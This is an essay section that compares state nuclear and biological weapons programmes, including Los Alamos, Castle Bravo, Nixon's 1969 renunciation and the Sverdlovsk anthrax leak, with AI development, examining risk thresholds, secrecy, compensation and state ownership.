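Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left on Christmas Eve 1944. He wrote in *Rotblat Account* that once it was clear Germany had given up on building a bomb, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He had already been shaken that March, when General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally.

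Rotblat asked why others who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), a history of the scientists' movement he helped to found, he attributed the undiminished pace of work largely to inertia.

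Security rules also made it harder for others to follow him. Intelligence officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Their chief conceded the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

The case shows that fear of a rival can start a project that continues after the fear has gone. It is weaker evidence about the risk threshold. If the example developer loses its rival, its threshold falls from 30% to 10%, which changes its decision only if the risk is between those two figures. The scientists thought the risk of igniting the atmosphere was close to zero, so even a much lower threshold would not have stopped them. The war with Japan and the prospect of rivalry with the Soviet Union also gave the government new reasons to continue.

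A new rival had a more visible effect. Scientists had discussed a hydrogen bomb since 1942 without much urgency. After the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in September 1949, a small group began to push for one, as Wellerstein (2026) recounts in *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*. The government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme, but President Truman overruled them in January 1950.

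### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, but it yielded 15 megatons. Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which added to the explosion. The designers had assumed that a poorly understood reaction would not matter, rather than assuming the worst where they lacked data, as Konopinski and his co-authors had done.

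The military and scientific leaders of the test did not expect such a large explosion, but they knew that fallout was a danger. Forecasts in the hours before the test showed the wind turning towards inhabited atolls in the east, and the leaders still went ahead. The United States had moved the people of Rongelap Atoll away before much smaller tests in 1946, but it did not move them before the 1954 test.

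Radioactive ash fell on Rongelap that day, and islanders suffered burns, vomiting and hair loss. American forces evacuated them about two days later. Many of Rongelap's children later developed thyroid tumours. The fallout reached more than 230 islanders and 28 American servicemen on nearby atolls. It also covered a Japanese fishing boat with 23 crew, one of whom died that September. Rotblat analysed the fallout from the boat and deduced that the bomb had a final fission stage, which made its fallout far worse. According to *The Early Days of Pugwash*, the American authorities were trying to hide this.

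The United States was testing hydrogen bombs because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had tested a thermonuclear device the previous August. That rivalry does not explain why officials left Rongelap inhabited, since fewer than a hundred people lived there and moving them would hardly have delayed the bomb. The islanders lived in a territory that the United States governed for the United Nations, and they had no vote in American elections, so officials could put them at risk without having to answer to them.

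### Compensation decades later

In 1986 the United States settled all the Marshall Islands' nuclear claims with a $150 million fund. A tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion in damages, but the fund ran out before it could pay most of that. Congress approved more money for the islands in 2024, though the United States still regards the 1986 agreement as final.

Americans living downwind of the tests in Nevada also struggled to get compensation. In 1984 a trial judge found the government negligent in several of their cases, but an appeals court reversed the judgment in 1987 because the law protects officials' policy decisions from such claims. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offers fixed payments to people with certain cancers if they lived downwind, took part in tests or worked with uranium. Claimants do not have to prove that radiation caused their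 illness.

The US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act lapsed in June 2024, and Congress revived it in July 2025. Payments to downwind residents rose from $50,000 to $100,000, and people who had lived near the Trinity test site in New Mexico became eligible for the first time, 80 years after the test. They have until the end of 2027 to apply. The law does not cover the Marshall Islanders.

By the time it lapsed, the programme had awarded about $2.6 billion. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study by Stephen Schwartz and colleagues, put American spending on nuclear weapons up to 1996 at nearly $5.5 trillion, so the payments came to about 0.05% of that spending. Payments that small would not have deterred the government even if it had known the amount in advance. They also came so late that most of the officials who approved the tests had retired or died.

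A state may therefore be able to pay for recoverable harm but have little reason to prevent it. A private company that had caused the same injuries might have been sued within a few years, although governments can weaken that pressure by capping companies' liability, as they have for nuclear power.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. It did not wait for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same. Nixon said such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

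The decision to abandon biological weapons served American interests. Nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, so biological weapons added little, and they were unreliable in battle because germs act slowly and depend on the weather. They were also cheap. If American scientists perfected them, poorer countries could copy the results and threaten a superpower they could never match in nuclear weapons. Abandoning biological weapons could discourage other countries from acquiring them, and it also answered critics at home and abroad during the Vietnam War.

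The United States had a low risk threshold because it had little to gain from success and little to lose if a rival took the lead. If the example developer gained 2 from success instead of 10 and lost nothing to a rival's lead, it would accept a risk of only about 2%. The same reasoning would favour restraint in AI if a government thought it could protect itself in other ways, or that its own progress would mostly help its rivals catch up. Governments that expect AI to determine which countries are powerful will think they have much more to gain from success and to lose from a rival's lead.

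In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international body. The plan failed, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies that blame the failure partly on the Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. In 1969 the United States gave up its own biological weapons first and asked for nothing in return. This looked fairer than the Baruch Plan, but it left the United States with no way to check what the Soviet Union did next.

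### Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development of such weapons from 1975, while greatly expanding its own programme in secret. Ken Alibek, a senior official in that programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons, and assumed the Americans were cheating too. A state's restraint may therefore do nothing to reassure a rival that cannot verify it.

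In early April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the security service, confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. In 1992 President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) traced the outbreak to a military microbiology centre in the city. The researchers visited Sverdlovsk, interviewed survivors and victims' families, and identified 77 patients, of whom at least 66 had died. Most of the patients had spent their days in a narrow strip running south from the centre to the edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction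 on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. The release may have been only between a few milligrams and about a gram of spores.

Workers at the centre knew that anthrax was deadly, and the state chose to produce it inside a city of more than a million people. The people harmed were neighbours who did not know what the centre made. Alibek later gave a second-hand account of the cause, in which one shift removed a clogged filter and the next started the machinery without replacing it.

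Concealment probably led to more deaths after the accident. Some victims fell ill up to six weeks after the release, so a prompt warning would have given doctors time to protect many of them with antibiotics. Instead, doctors had to work out for themselves what they were treating, and officials began vaccinating people only in mid-April.

### Secrecy and state ownership

Governments owned all of these programmes, but outsiders learned about them at very different speeds.

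| Programme | What outsiders knew | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|
| American hydrogen bomb tests | A Japanese newspaper reported the fishermen's illness 15 days after Castle Bravo | Kept testing with a larger danger zone, then agreed in 1963 to end tests in the atmosphere |
| American biological weapons | Congress and the press debated the programme in 1968 and 1969 | Ended the programme in 1969 |
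| Soviet biological weapons | Rumours of the Sverdlovsk outbreak reached the West within a year, but official confirmation took 13 years | Moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan and continued |

State ownership cannot explain these differences, because it was the same in all three cases. Secrecy fits them better, since the Soviet Union concealed the most and changed course the least. But the Soviet Union was also a dictatorship without free courts or newspapers, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of secrecy from that of the political system. Openness about Castle Bravo was also partly luck rather than choice, because the exposed fishermen sailed home to Japan, where the US government did not control the press.

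Ownership also helps a state keep secrets. A company can withhold its own test results, but a state can also send a security service such as the KGB to a hospital and classify victims' medical files. A government that took over a private AI developer would gain some of these powers. Whether it became more reckless would depend largely on whether inspectors, courts and journalists could still find out what went wrong.

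### How far the comparison holds

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened in them, so they are weak evidence of how often states take such risks. Sweden explored nuclear weapons for two decades and quietly dropped the idea around 1970, but few accounts of arms races mention it. Germany's failure to pursue a bomb on a large scale is famous mainly because its enemies feared it was doing so.

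None of the cases shows a state knowingly accepting a large risk that its own technology would destroy everyone. The risk of igniting the atmosphere was far too small to qualify, and Castle Bravo and Sverdlovsk did terrible harm to their victims but never threatened the governments responsible. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a new danger, unlike those of past arms races. These cases are therefore better evidence of how states treat accidents they can survive than of how they would treat a chance of extinction.

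Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history lists several differences that limit the comparison. Inspectors can find a uranium plant more easily than a piece of software, AI is developing faster, and there is much less agreement about its dangers than there was about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Private companies also dominate AI, whereas states took control of nuclear technology early on.

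Hatz argues that the comparison is useful anyway, because it can show what would not work. For example, in one of the reviewed studies, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying at Los Alamos that AI developers should not put off safety work until the last moment, because even with wartime security, rivals would stay close behind and leave little time for it.

The difference in ownership could both increase and reduce risk. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government promised to cover its losses. For that work, DuPont had no product to sell and no competitor to beat. Today's AI developers have both, so they may hurry even when their government does not want them to. But their staff are freer to object. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, whereas employees of AI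 companies could sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter openly. They could lose that freedom if a government classified their work.
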